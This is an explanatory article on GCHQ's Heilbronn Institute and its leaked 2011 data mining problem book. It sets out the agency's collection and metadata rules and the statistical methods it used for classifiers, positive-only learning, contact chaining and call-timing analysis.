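# GCHQ's Heilbronn Institute and the Leaked Data Mining Problem Book

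## The institute, the problem book and the data behind it

Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is the British agency that gathers intelligence from intercepted communications (signals intelligence). The Heilbronn Institute for Mathematical Research (HIMR) is its partnership with university mathematicians. The institute opened in 2005 with the University of Bristol as its main academic partner, and its researchers spend half their working time on secret problems for GCHQ. In September 2011 GCHQ wrote the 96-page, top secret *HIMR Data Mining Research Problem Book* for them. It contains four groups of open research problems in machine learning and network analysis, and a guide to the intercepted data that the mathematicians could use to test their ideas. The book became public in February 2016, among the files that Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency (NSA) contractor,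 had leaked.

### The institute

GCHQ had for years used academics as part-time consultants. According to *Elmer Gethin Rees, 1941–2019*, an obituary of the institute's first director (Jones, 2025), the agency came to want more than this because mathematics was becoming more important in its classified research, and the work needed strong mathematicians who would work in teams. GCHQ decided to create a new institute, "a kind of modern version of the war-time Bletchley Park", the British codebreaking centre. The institute began as a three-year trial, with contracts that let GCHQ close it at three years' notice.

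Outsiders first heard of the plan through a job advertisement spotted by Times Higher Education. It offered £75,000 a year, an unusually high salary for a pure mathematician, to lead a government-sponsored institute in Bristol with a team of 30. Only British nationals could apply. The University of Bristol, one of several universities that had bid for the institute, at first said only that it was a major coup. Times Higher Education then found out that GCHQ was behind it. David Youdan, executive director of the Institute for Mathematics and its Applications, thought that only 50 or so academics in the country were qualified to join, so some mathematicians saw a team of 30 as a brain drain.

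The institute is named after the mathematician Hans Heilbronn. Rees, a topologist, left a chair at Edinburgh to run it, and started with a deputy, two administrators and no members. According to Jones, Rees had to recruit people for a job half of which he could not describe, and they had to sign the Official Secrets Act to get it. When he stepped down in 2009, there were about 30 members, with roughly three research fellows for every academic consultant. The institute became permanent in 2011, the year of the problem book.

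The institute has kept growing, adding premises in London and then an office in Manchester, planned for 2019. The University of Manchester's *National mathematical institute partners with University to open Manchester office* put the number of fellows at more than 30 when the move was announced. In 2021 UK Research and Innovation, the government research funder, granted the institute £20 million from a £300 million package for mathematics. According to the University of Bristol's *Future of mathematics on global stage looks brighter*, the grant was to pay for more fellowships and doctoral studentships, among other things. By September 2025 the institute had over 70 members at any one time, about 50 of them research fellows, and was supporting over 80 PhD students, according to the Heilbronn Institute's *Heilbronn Research Fellowships* (2025). That was roughly double the figure of over 40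 students given in early 2023 by the University of Bristol's *Professor Catherine Hobbs appointed Chair of the Heilbronn Institute for Mathematical Research*. The Heilbronn Institute's *Academic Partnerships* page names 16 universities where it supports students, from Swansea to Edinburgh, and describes the funding as a way to secure the country's supply of mathematicians.

Heilbronn fellowships starting on 1 October 2026 are three-year posts at Bristol, Manchester, Imperial College London or King's College London, paying £46,982 to £53,753 a year. That includes a £3,500 supplement for what the institute calls the "distinctive nature" of the posts. Fellows spend half their time on "external" research, which can be on any mathematics they like and which they can publish as usual. They spend the other half on "internal" research for GCHQ, on problems that the Head of the institute chooses with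 the agency. They do the internal research in secure premises and may not discuss it elsewhere, even in general terms, without GCHQ's explicit permission. Fellows must pass Developed Vetting, a high level of British security clearance, and accept limits on travel to certain countries. A fellow who loses the clearance can lose the job. The institute owns all intellectual property from the internal research, and GCHQ gets a free licence on any exploitable invention from the external research.

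Because of these rules, outsiders see far more of the institute's external research than of its internal work. On its twentieth anniversary, the Heilbronn Institute (2025) reported over 600 papers from its members' external research in ten years. No public count exists for any of the internal half, which is why a leaked list of problems is of such interest.

### Data mining joins the pure mathematics

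In its first years the institute's secret work was mainly cryptographic. According to the problem book, GCHQ widened it for two reasons. In 2010 the Government Office for Science reviewed GCHQ's technology research and found scope for longer-term research, and the institute had already "shown its mettle" in a graph mining workshop in 2008. A graph here is a network of points and connections, such as phones and the calls between them. GCHQ also saw the institute as a key part of its plan to engage with universities.

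A GCHQ slide deck from two months before the problem book, *Cloud Developers Exchange July 2011*, which The Intercept published in 2015, suggests a further motive for seeking help from the institute's security-cleared mathematicians. The agency's data mining researchers told colleagues that tools were not what limited their work. They said that finding unknown targets depended on new and fragile techniques, and on having enough people with the skill to develop them. They admitted that they had tried only very simple methods for recommender systems, which shops use to suggest books, and saw potential for long-term research there.

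The work was to start in October 2011 and run for at least three years, in four areas:

- Beyond supervised learning: how to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort new items into categories, when few of the examples come with a reliable answer.
- Information flow in graphs: whether the timing of contacts is enough to tell that a message has passed from one person to a second and on to a third, without sight of what anyone said.
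- Streaming exploratory data analysis: how to understand and visualise data that arrives continuously and passes by once.
- Streaming expiring graphs: how to keep a current picture of a network of contacts while new contacts come in and old ones lapse.

Researchers could divide their classified time among the four as they saw fit. GCHQ hoped for papers, secret or open, and for working software it could take over.

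Open papers were part of the plan. GCHQ reasoned that intercepted data is sensitive but that general methods for analysing it often are not, since everyone with large datasets wants to "count it, classify it and cluster it". A researcher could remove the references to intelligence, rerun the method on public data and submit the work to a journal. Researchers could not do this with methods too closely tied to a secret situation, or with those where GCHQ thought it was ahead of the outside world and wanted to stay ahead. Some of the institute's open papers on data analysis may therefore have begun as work on intercepted communications, and readers could not tell which.

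GCHQ wrote the problem book for readers beyond the institute. The copy list on the title page has 18 entries. It starts with three research divisions of the NSA and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and includes the signals agencies of Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance. The fifth entry is blacked out. The blog emptywheel, in *Data Mining Research Problem Book, Working Thread*, guessed that it was Sandia, another American laboratory, or else a university or a company. The wide circulation fits the contents, since GCHQ pointed the mathematicians to allied researchers already working on most of the problems and urged them to get in touch.

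### Publication and authorship

The problem book reached the public through Boing Boing's *Snowden intelligence docs reveal UK spooks' malware checklist* (2016), which introduced it alongside a second leaked document and a Sherlock Holmes short story written for an exhibition by the film-maker Laura Poitras at the Whitney Museum in New York. The second document, GCHQ's *What's the worst that could happen?*, is a three-page list of risks for staff to consider when they ask a minister to approve an operation, and has no connection with the institute.

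The July 2011 slide deck, published earlier, on 25 September 2015, helps establish the problem book's origin and date. Both documents mention a store of internet connection records called FIVE ALIVE, a computing project called SILVER LINING and graph software called Bagel, then still under development. Agreement on such small details is good evidence that the two documents come from the same organisation at the same time. It is weaker as independent confirmation, because both came from Snowden's archive.

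The problem book's title page gives its author as "OPC-MCR, GCHQ", a unit of the agency, and the Heilbronn Institute appears on the copy list as a recipient. Throughout the text, "we" means GCHQ, which offers problems and data to "HIMR researchers". Some press coverage gets this wrong. The Benton Institute's *GCHQ's data-mining techniques revealed in new Snowden leak*, a digest of news coverage, attributes the book to researchers at the Heilbronn Institute, and The Bristol Cable's *Bristol University working with the surveillance state* (2017) calls it "HIMR penned". People from the institute may well have contributed, since the authors thank many contributors across the Five Eyes. The safest reading is that the book records what GCHQ wanted from the mathematicians, and it is poor evidence of what they proposed, let alone what they did.

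### From the cable to the researcher

Because GCHQ was writing for newcomers, the problem book includes a plain account of how the agency collected and processed communications in 2011. Some of the material came from traditional masts and dishes that pick up radio and satellite signals. Some came from British phone and internet companies, which a minister's warrant could compel to hand over the data for one line or account. Most of what matters for data mining came from access points inside the networks, where GCHQ could attach a probe to an internet link and read whatever passed through it.

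The standard link carried 10 gigabits a second. GCHQ had been building up its collection from links of this size since about 2008, and by September 2011 it had about 200 under sustained collection, divided among Cheltenham, Bude in Cornwall and a third site codenamed LECKWITH. It could access many more links than it could process at once, so it chose among them by connecting each in turn to a probe for 15 minutes to see what kind of traffic it carried. It changed its selection as its needs changed. This was a nuisance for the researchers, because a sudden drop in someone's traffic might mean only that GCHQ had unplugged a link or that a machine had failed.

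This was too much data to store. A full link of that speed carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, or about 108 terabytes a day, and 200 full links would carry over 20 petabytes a day. Special hardware therefore first compared each packet (the small unit in which the internet moves data) with a limited set of patterns and discarded the vast majority. Software then reassembled the matching packets into sessions and passed them on.

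The next step depended on whether the data counted as metadata or content. Metadata is roughly the part of a signal that the network needs to set up the communication, and content is everything else. In a phone call, the two numbers are metadata and the voices are content. The distinction is harder to draw on the internet, and GCHQ warned its readers that the legal and policy interpretations were "not always intuitive". In an email, the sender and all the recipients, including those in blind copy, are metadata, while the subject line and body are content. For a web page, the name of the server is metadata and the rest of the address is content. If someone opens an article about bankruptcy on a newspaper's site, the newspaper's name is metadata, but the part of the address that identifies the article is content.

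GCHQ drew the line there because the network needs the server's name, "or rather its IP address", to deliver the request. The network uses the numerical address, rather than the name, for delivery. One of the datasets offered to the institute stretched the principle further. When a browser requests a page, it often also reports which page the user was on before. GCHQ kept the server names of both pages, at around 20,000 records a second, and treated the pair as metadata, although the network doesn't need to know the previous site to deliver the next page. In practice, the boundary limited how much of an address GCHQ could keep, but still allowed the agency to follow people from site to site using data it classed as metadata.

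The distinction mattered because GCHQ faced strict legal and policy limits on content and was much freer with metadata. It therefore kept metadata "unselected", without regard to whose it was. The problem book says "we pull everything we see". GCHQ could probably do this while discarding most packets because most traffic is content, so a system can drop nearly all of it by volume and still keep a record of who contacted whom. GCHQ generally processed content only for targets, whom it recognised by selectors (phone numbers, email addresses or ranges of internet addresses) from a central database. It also collected some unselected content for surveys and research, under tight rules on access, and its analysts could not usually write reports from it.

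GCHQ stored the content that survived in conventional databases. Some of the surviving metadata went into databases designed to answer one type of question quickly, such as what a given internet address had been doing. Neither kind suited the institute's purposes. GCHQ recommended that the mathematicians develop their methods on Hadoop, for stored data, or DISTILLERY, for streams, so that the agency could easily adopt any that worked.

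Hadoop is a software framework that spreads a large dataset over many ordinary computers and runs the computation where the data is stored. GCHQ's two biggest clusters had 897 machines at Cheltenham and 800 at Bude. A Hadoop job has two stages, map and reduce. In an example from the July 2011 slide deck, GCHQ counted how often it saw each internet identifier in each country each week. In the map stage, every machine reads its share of the records and writes a short note for each sighting, giving the identifier (such as an email address), the country and the week. The framework then sorts the notes by identifier, and in the reduce stage the machines add them up. One address in the slides was seen 17 times in Pakistan and twice in the United Kingdom. According to the slides, this process condenses trillions of events into billions of profiles, which an analyst can then search for identifiers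 that fit a particular pattern of travel.

The stored metadata typically went back six months. Hadoop could run almost any query on it, but slowly. It was poor at algorithms that go over the same data repeatedly, as many algorithms for networks do, because it had to write everything to disk between rounds.

DISTILLERY was built for the opposite case. The NSA and IBM's research arm developed it, with GCHQ's involvement, and IBM began selling it in 2010 as InfoSphere Streams. A user sets up a chain of small operations, and each record flows through the chain as it arrives. The output is a stream of answers, so someone who knows the question in advance may never need to store the data. GCHQ estimated that the system could alert an analyst within a second of an event, and noted that the analyst would take longer to react. The system could also act by itself, for instance by starting to collect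 more detailed data on the identifiers involved. Records could go missing, however, because a program that fell behind the live feed was supposed to drop data rather than hold up everyone else using it.

One live feed carried telephone call records at around 5,000 a second, or over 400 million a day, which GCHQ called "a relatively low rate". The records covered international calls better than domestic ones. Another live feed, FIVE ALIVE, carried around a million records a second, which would come to some 86 billion a day at a constant rate. Each record covered one connection between two internet addresses and gave the time, the addresses, the ports (numbers that can indicate the type of service) and the protocol.

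This is more than The Intercept (2015) reported from other GCHQ documents, which was 30 billion metadata records a day in 2010 and 50 billion in 2012, with work under way to double capacity to 100 billion. The figures need not conflict, because The Intercept's cover records that GCHQ logged, while a stream can include records that nobody keeps. A million a second is also a round number that may describe busy hours. Both sources imply tens of billions of records a day.

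The institute's researchers could work with all of this data once they had taken GCHQ's training in the legal rules. They could use the live streams, run jobs on the six-month store, or start with smaller files that GCHQ had prepared for particular problems.

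## Training classifiers with few or unreliable labels

The first group of problems concerns supervised learning, which means training classifiers on labelled data, or examples with known answers. A spam filter, for example, trains on emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. Many supervised learning methods are highly accurate on real data, but GCHQ admitted that they had made "surprisingly little impact" on its work.

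The main obstacle was the labels. Someone has to mark many examples with the right answer, which takes time, and even an expert can't always work out that answer from intercepted data. GCHQ also had to label new examples periodically, because communications change and a classifier trained on old traffic slowly goes out of date (concept drift). In 2011, the agency warned the institute that its own collection had changed considerably since 2006, when it labelled email addresses for research on spam.

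Over the previous ten years, researchers at GCHQ and the NSA had built classifiers to find spammers, payphones, drug smugglers, web pages about weapons of mass destruction and messages hidden inside images (steganography), and to identify the type of application generating internet traffic. The problem book lists these as research examples and says that few applications of supervised learning had reached operational use. The blog emptywheel, however, presented the same examples as areas where GCHQ had been successful.

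### Random Forests

Four of these six projects used a Random Forest, a method published in 2001 that the NSA adopted very early. A Random Forest consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts items by a series of questions. In a tree for recognising payphones, the first question might be whether a number makes more than 50 calls a day, and the next whether it ever receives any.

To grow one tree, the program draws a random sample of the labelled phones, putting each phone back after each draw, so some appear several times and about a third don't appear at all. It then picks a few features at random (measured properties, such as calls per day), finds the one that best separates payphones from other phones, and splits the sample on it. It does the same within each branch, with a fresh random choice of features at every split, and doesn't trim the tree afterwards. It grows many trees this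 way, often hundreds. To classify a new number, it runs the number through every tree and takes a vote. A single untrimmed tree tends to fit chance patterns in its own sample, but the trees come from different samples and features, so many of their errors cancel out.

According to GCHQ, Random Forests typically gave high accuracy with little tuning, and they suited intercepted data. They can handle a mixture of counts, categories and features that are a bit of both, such as port numbers, where neighbouring ports sometimes have related uses and sometimes don't. A zero in the data might mean that a phone made no calls, or that GCHQ wasn't collecting the link that carried them. A tree can put the zeros in their own branch, whereas a linear model has to treat zero as slightly less than one.

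The drawback was that nobody could give an analyst a simple reason for a forest's decision, which might rest on hundreds of trees. GCHQ thought this lowered analysts' trust in the predictions. The NSA was working on the problem using Treebeard and other techniques, and GCHQ hoped for models with a broad explanation that held in most cases, even if there were complicated exceptions. Trust mattered because GCHQ did not expect its methods to work without analysts. In the slides from July 2011, GCHQ's researchers described a way to find unknown targets by their behaviour, and warned that it was effective only when combined with analysts' knowledge of other patterns of behaviour.

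### Learning from unlabelled data

GCHQ's first proposed remedy was semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The unlabelled examples can help if they show where the data naturally divides. For example, if phones fall into two clusters by pattern of use, and the few known payphones are all in one cluster, a classifier can place its boundary in the gap between them, even though most of the phones are unlabelled.

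This might not work at GCHQ, because the agency also said that its data did not often show simple clusters. It knew of no strong theoretical results on when unlabelled data helps, and asked the mathematicians for a theory or, failing that, some rules of thumb. Many semi-supervised methods were also too slow, because the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of examples, n. A million examples would take around 10^18 steps. GCHQ wanted methods that grow as n log n, which would take around 20 million.

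GCHQ wanted semi-supervised learning partly because it had far more metadata than usable content, but often needed the content to determine the correct label. Where researchers had content, they could use it to label the matching metadata, then train a classifier to run on all the metadata.

GCHQ mostly processed content for its targets, who aren't typical. As a hypothetical example, an email address that writes to 500 people at once might usually belong to an extremist group among targets, but to a shop or a school among everyone else. A classifier trained on the targets would associate mass mailings with extremism and flag the shops. Testing it on labelled examples held back from training wouldn't reveal the mistake, because those examples come from targets too. Millions of unlabelled addresses might not help either, since they include nothing to correct the false association.

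This bias is milder when selection depends only on the metadata. If GCHQ had content from only one country, a classifier could still be sound for that country. The bias is worse when selection depends on the label itself, as when GCHQ reads someone's email because it already suspects them. Statisticians call such labels "missing not at random". GCHQ pointed to a 2005 method for inferring how the labelled examples were selected, but left the institute to find out whether valid models were possible.

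Active learning is a special case of semi-supervised learning that aims to make better use of human effort. The program chooses which examples a person should label, usually the most informative ones, and chooses again after each answer. On a live stream, this could also keep a classifier up to date, since the program can request labels for new kinds of traffic as they appear. GCHQ saw two dangers. The program may keep refining its current model and never select the examples that would show it to be wrong. And if the model later proves unsuitable, the labelled examples may be a poor basis for a different one, because the program chose them to suit the first. One contributor suggested asking people to rank two or three items, which may be easier than giving each one a label or score.

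### Weak labels and dependent scores

GCHQ could also accept labels that were sometimes wrong, known as weak labels. Some come from tired or mistaken experts, and others from automatic rules. For its work on steganography, GCHQ took many intercepted images and hid data in some of them. It then labelled the rest "clean", although a few might already have contained hidden data. The institute was to find out how much such errors harm different methods, and whether an algorithm could compensate for them.

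A related problem was how to combine several uncertain scores. GCHQ had different methods for judging whether two identifiers were connected, based on their contacts, the timing of their activity and their locations. If the methods were independent and each gave a proper likelihood, one could multiply the results. For example, if the evidence from each of two methods is ten times more likely when two people are connected than when they aren't, the combined evidence is 100 times more likely. But if both methods rely on the same phone calls, the second adds nothing and the right figure is still ten, so multiplying the scores overstates the evidence.

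GCHQ suggested treating one score as a weak label and the others as features, so that a method for weak labels could learn how to combine the scores. It also pointed to medical statistics, where researchers estimate the accuracy of several diagnostic tests without knowing for certain which patients are ill. For practice, it offered data on the locations of internet addresses. Commercial location data was sometimes poor in the parts of the world that interested GCHQ, so the agency added locations that people had given in user profiles and web forms. Each source came with a confidence of high, medium or low, but "high" did not mean the same in the commercial data as in GCHQ's.

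### The labelled datasets

The institute received several labelled datasets from earlier projects:

| Data | Labelled examples | Features | What the labels give |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Logos in online videos | 530 | 64 | Which of 109 logos |
| Email addresses | 1,809 | 143 | Which of 11 types of sender |
| Web pages | 6,705 | 200 | Type of weapon, or not of interest |
| Internet connections | 799,541 | 51 | Type of application, 15 broad or 39 detailed |
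| Images | 1,550,000 | 661 | Amount of hidden data, if any |
| Payphones | 97,993 | None supplied | Known payphones only |

Labels were scarce, as the small sets show. Of the 109 logos, 67 appear only once, so a researcher can't use any of those for both training and testing. The image set is large because a computer labelled the images.

GCHQ wanted the mathematicians to use these datasets to test new methods, not to achieve the highest accuracy. Most were fully labelled, so ordinary supervised learning would probably do well on them. A researcher could hide or corrupt some of the labels, try a new method, and check the results against the original labels. Most of the datasets were poor for studying change over time. The internet connections were an exception because they came from seven links and covered a little over a year.

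### Payphones and positive-only learning

For payphones, GCHQ had lists of numbers it knew to be payphones, but no list of numbers it knew were not. Of the 97,993 known payphones, 93,634 were Spanish, and GCHQ thought the Spanish list was nearly complete. The others came from partial lists for Pakistan (3,235 numbers), Barbados (761) and Suriname (363). GCHQ wanted to use call records to complete the partial lists and to find payphones in other countries.

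Analysts had two reasons to identify payphones. Many unconnected people share a payphone, so following contacts through one can lead to strangers. Some targets also used payphones to avoid surveillance, so calls between payphones were a starting point for finding them. GCHQ expected to adopt a complete working system directly.

The simplest approach is to treat every number that isn't on the list of known payphones as an ordinary phone. According to the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), people often do this because it lets them use standard methods, although the assumption is obviously false. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to correct for it. They assumed that every payphone has the same chance, c, of being on the list, whatever its call pattern. A classifier is first trained to predict whether a number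 is on the list. If it gives a phone with call pattern x the probability g(x), the probability that the phone is a payphone is g(x)/c. If the list contains a fifth of all payphones and g(x) is 0.1, the phone has a probability of 0.1/0.2, or one half, of being a payphone.

This formula requires c, which Elkan and Noto estimated by averaging g(x) over known positives. In a test on protein records, with 348 positives hidden among 4,906 unlabelled records, their estimates were within 0.15% of the best value obtainable from the true labels. Their better method scored 0.942 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 0.947 for a classifier trained with all the true labels.

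The title of an internal NSA paper from February 2010 called Elkan and Noto's paper "fatally flawed". GCHQ repeated the claim that Elkan and Noto had made an error but did not identify it. Later public research suggests what it may have been. Elkan and Noto justified averaging by assuming that anything that looks like a known positive is certainly positive. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) explains that this assumption fails when the two classes overlap. The estimate of c is then too low, and the estimated share of positives is too high.

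Suppose 100 phones have the same call pattern, and 50 of them are payphones, the only ones in the data. If c is 0.2, the list contains ten of them, and g(x) is 0.1 for all 100 phones. The average of g(x) over the known payphones is also 0.1, so the method takes c to be 0.1, calculates 0.1/0.1 = 1, and classifies all 100 phones as payphones. The formula g(x)/c is still correct, but the estimate of c is wrong. Elkan and Noto's good results are consistent with this, because a classifier with all the labels could separate their two kinds of protein almost perfectly.

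According to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), no estimator can determine c from the data alone, because a short list could mean that there are few positives or that most of them are missing from it. Determining c requires a further assumption, and the strongest is that the classes don't overlap.

GCHQ's lists also break the assumption of random selection, because a Spanish payphone was almost certain to be on a list and a Pakistani one probably much less so. A classifier trained on all the lists together might learn to recognise Spanish phones rather than payphones. It may be better to treat Spain as an ordinary supervised problem, since almost no Spanish number missing from the list is a payphone. The hard part is then applying the resulting classifier to countries where people use payphones differently and GCHQ collects different calls.

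### Ranking tests without the right answers

Phones can be ranked without knowing c because, as Elkan and Noto pointed out, dividing every score by the same constant leaves the order unchanged. GCHQ had a similar way to compare whole tests, which it called "quasi-power" and traced to one of its own reports from 2006. It had used the idea successfully to detect botnets (networks of hijacked computers). A short calculation shows why such a comparison can work, though the problem book doesn't derive the result.

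Take a set in which an unknown share π is truly positive, and suppose that the rest resemble the general population. A test has a detection rate β, the share of true positives that it flags, and a false positive rate α, the share of negatives that it flags. It therefore flags this share of the set:

πβ + (1 − π)α

If positives are rare in the general population, one can set α by adjusting each test until it flags, say, 1% of a random sample. All the tests then have the same α, and π is the same because they run on the same set. Only β can differ, so the test that flags the largest share has the highest detection rate. If π is 30%, a test that detects half of the positives flags 15.7% of the set, and one that detects 70% flags 21.7%. If π is 60%, they flag 30.4% and 42.4%, so the tests rank in the same order.

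This ranks the tests but doesn't give their detection rates, which require π. Jain and colleagues showed in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that performance measures can be corrected once this share is known. The ranking can also be wrong if the negatives in the set are unusual. For example, if someone compiled a set of suspected payphones by looking for busy numbers, a test that flags busy numbers will look better than it is.

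GCHQ also wanted a theorem stating exactly when positive-only learning is possible. Part of the answer was already public. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) restates a 2002 result for cases where some rule from a known family separates the classes without error. The method is to choose, from the rules that cover every known positive, the one that flags the fewest unlabelled examples. Given enough random examples, this rule is very likely to be nearly correct, and the number needed depends on how flexible the family of rules is. This is quasi-power in reverse, because it holds detection of the known positives at 100% and looks for the lowest false positive rate. The theorem gives sufficient conditions, but GCHQ had asked for an "if and only if" result.

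### The cost of false positives

Even the best available test can produce too many false leads for an analyst to use. GCHQ told the mathematicians that an analyst might have time to follow up three leads if one was probably of interest, but that a list of 300 with five of interest would be "not much use".

This requirement is very strict when targets are rare. Imagine 10 million phone numbers, of which 100 belong to targets, and a test that detects 99% of targets and wrongly flags only 0.1% of other numbers. It finds 99 targets but also flags about 10,000 other numbers, so only about one lead in 100 is real. That is worse than the list GCHQ described as not much use. For one lead in three to be real, the test could wrongly flag only 198 numbers, a false positive rate of about 2 in 100,000. Raising the detection rate to 100% would find only one more target.

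Even measuring such a low rate takes a lot of data. GCHQ used 500,000 clean images to validate and test its steganography detectors, to be sure they would produce very few false positives. A detector with a false positive rate of 2 in 100,000 would flag about ten of those images. The 1,809 labelled email addresses are far too few for such a check. The requirement is less strict for payphones, because they are more common than terrorists and a mistake may only mislabel a number. But if analysts then treat calls between supposed payphones as suspicious, the errors carry over into the search for targets.

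### Research in 2025 and 2026

In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built the first benchmark for comparing methods of positive-only learning. No method was best on every dataset and measure, and some of the early, simple ones did well. They also found that many earlier studies had used known negatives to choose between versions of a model, although positive-only learning assumes that none are available.

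Wang and colleagues proved a result close to GCHQ's quasi-power. Classifiers are often measured by the chance that they score a random positive above a random negative. If unlabelled examples replace the negatives, the positives among them move every classifier's result towards one half in the same proportion. The classifiers' ranking does not change, so with enough data one can pick the best classifier without knowing the share of positives.

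The bigger change since 2011 is that language models can write labels. According to *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), earlier studies found that ChatGPT matched or outperformed paid online workers on several labelling tasks. The review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a project that produced 48,330 media-bias labels by majority vote of three models. Classifiers trained on these labels matched those trained on human labels, and outperformed the individual labelling models on several measures. The review also warns that such data can carry over or amplify the models' biases. A majority vote can't remove a bias that all the models share.

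The quality of a language model's labels varies a great deal with the task. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), a leading commercial model judged whether answers agreed with their source documents and was right only 74.9% of the time on one dataset. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), which links known software flaws to the techniques attackers use, trained its main classifier only on experts' labels and treated as an open question whether cheap labels from a language model would improve the classifier or add too much noise.

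One compromise is to combine many model-generated labels with a few trusted ones. Suppose a model marks 30% of a large collection of messages as spam. People then check a random sample, in which the model also marked 30%, and find that 26% of it is actually spam. They can subtract four percentage points from the estimate for the whole collection. The correction is uncertain when the sample is small, so *ABC-Align* (2026), which applies the idea to training language models, allows a limited amount of bias to reduce random error.

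These methods would have made labels much easier for GCHQ to get wherever it could read the content, but would not have solved the problem of labelling metadata when it lacked the content. If the trusted labels all came from targets, GCHQ would measure a model's errors on targets and apply the correction to everyone else.

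## Finding patterns in contacts, timing and changing networks

The other three groups of problems need few or no labels because they look for patterns in the communications graph, whose edges are the contacts between phones, email addresses or computers. GCHQ linked its interest in these patterns to a change in its targets. Analysts who studied a foreign ministry or an air force knew in advance whose communications mattered. In counter-terrorism, finding the targets had become one of the main problems, and GCHQ cited the men who bombed London on 7 July 2005 as people it had not identified as targets. Analysts also wanted to learn who gave the orders in a known group and which computers controlled a botnet.

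### Contact chaining

The most common way to find new targets was contact chaining. An analyst starts from one selector, such as a phone number from an informant, and looks at its contacts, then at their contacts. If each phone has 50 contacts, these two hops reach up to 2,500 phones.

One call to a pizzeria with 10,000 customers would connect the caller to all of them. GCHQ called such numbers "pizza nodes" and removed them before looking for links, because two people who order from the same pizzeria don't necessarily know each other. It had prepared a dataset in 2006 for training Random Forests to recognise them. Removing these numbers could also remove a real go-between who runs a busy shop. GCHQ asked the mathematicians how changing the cut-off for a pizza node affects distances in the graph.

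In GCHQ's *Contact Chaining* (2018), undated slides that The Intercept published, researchers explained that the networks were still too big after filtering, so they had started to score contacts to help analysts concentrate on the most important ones. Their prototype, CHART BREAKER, first scores each link, for instance by the emails that two people exchange. It then gives every target a weight and passes that weight along the links over several rounds, so that people beyond the targets' direct contacts also receive some. According to the speaker notes, this ranks non-targets "by suspiciousness". In the example on the slides, four personal addresses score between 42 and 95, while an address that sends prize offers scores 13 because a separate spam score lowers it.

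The method calculates closeness to targets, so a target's mother could easily rank first. The link scores were also partly guesswork. An email to one person is better evidence of a relationship than an email copied to 20, but it was unclear how much better. GCHQ compared its choice of weights to deciding how many bronze medals equal a gold, and asked for a method with a better theoretical basis.

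### Closed loops

Contact chaining requires a known target to start from. To find people whom nobody suspected, GCHQ looked for habits it had seen in earlier targets. Some of those targets had bought separate mobile phones and used them only to call each other, believing this to be safe, but it made them stand out. Most phones in a large call graph belong to one giant component, in which a path of calls connects any two phones. A group that calls only its own members forms a separate small component, which analysts called a closed loop.

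The July 2011 slides from GCHQ list "componentisation", the search for interesting small or large groups, among the standard operations its researchers were building for bulk data. *Graph theory in the operational environment* (2018), another leaked GCHQ slide deck, covers the search for "operational closed loops".

GCHQ pointed out that an intelligence agent and their handler, like terrorists, might keep phones just for each other, and it marked its interest in small components as very sensitive. A single call to a pizzeria can join a whole group to the giant component, so GCHQ also wanted to find near-cliques, groups in which almost everyone calls everyone else and few members call outsiders. If a new number joins such a group just as an old one goes silent, someone has probably changed phones.

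GCHQ asked the mathematicians for the usual distribution of component sizes, to judge how surprising a small component was. This suggests that the agency had no reliable figure for how often a closed loop has an innocent explanation.

### Timing as evidence of a link

The information flow problem area concerns messages that pass from person to person. GCHQ imagined extracting these flows from the calls around a group of targets and using them to tell commanders from middlemen and operatives. If a commander disappeared, a change in the flows might show how the group had reorganised. For a botnet, the flows might lead from infected machines back to the owner.

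GCHQ deliberately left the mathematicians to define a flow, but it did define a cascade, the shape it expected an algorithm to report. A cascade has one source and one or more end points, with directed paths from the source to each of them, and no step happens before the step that leads to it. Because the algorithm has little besides metadata to use, it has to rely mostly on timing.

The agency's first attempt was Chains, part of Remit, a tool the contractor Detica had developed by 2001. The user sets a maximum time between consecutive contacts and a minimum chain length. Suppose A calls B at 10:00, B calls C at 10:04 and C calls D at 10:09. With a limit of ten minutes and a minimum of three calls, Chains reports the path from A to D. In trials, this rule produced useful intelligence on calls around known targets.

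Chains failed on busy phones. If a taxi office makes calls at random, one every five minutes on average, the chance that it makes one within ten minutes of any incoming call is 86%, so Chains would treat most of these calls as messages passed on.

PRIME TIME, from 2004, corrected for this. It takes the mean gap *m* between a phone's calls and assumes that the gaps follow an exponential distribution, which is what one gets when calls occur at random at a constant rate. The chance of a call within a wait *w* is then

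p = 1 − exp(−w/m)

If a phone makes a call every eight hours on average, a call four minutes after an incoming one gives p ≈ 0.008, so coincidence is unlikely. If it makes one every five minutes, the same wait gives p ≈ 0.55 and is not evidence of a link. PRIME TIME counted two calls as related if p fell below a chosen threshold. It also combined the p-values for long or repeated chains, though GCHQ admitted that its rules for this were ad hoc and that in practice it had computed only chains of two calls.

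The assumption of a constant rate is a serious weakness, because calling rates vary as people sleep and work. Suppose the phone that averages eight hours between calls makes its three daily calls between six and nine in the evening. Its mean gap within those hours is one hour, and p for the four-minute wait rises from 0.008 to 0.064.

By 2011 GCHQ's best general test was a statistic called PCG, which it had described in a report two years earlier. It compares two whole histories of calls, and it handles busy phones differently. Take the time between two of A's calls, which is presumably the kind of interval that the test uses, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. If B makes k calls in that interval and pays no attention to A, B's calls should fall evenly across it. The first of them then has what statisticians call a Beta(1, k) distribution, and the chance that it comes at or before x is

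p = 1 − (1 − x)^k

If B makes three calls in an interval of 100 minutes and the first comes after two minutes, p is 1 − 0.98³, or about 0.059. One such result is weak evidence, but the test repeats the calculation for every interval and combines the p-values by Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p and compares the total with what chance would produce. Ten intervals like this one give a combined p-value of about 0.00002. The test needs no separate correction for busy phones, because a larger k makes an early first call less surprising. According to GCHQ, PCG performed better than more complicated methods on the standard test data.

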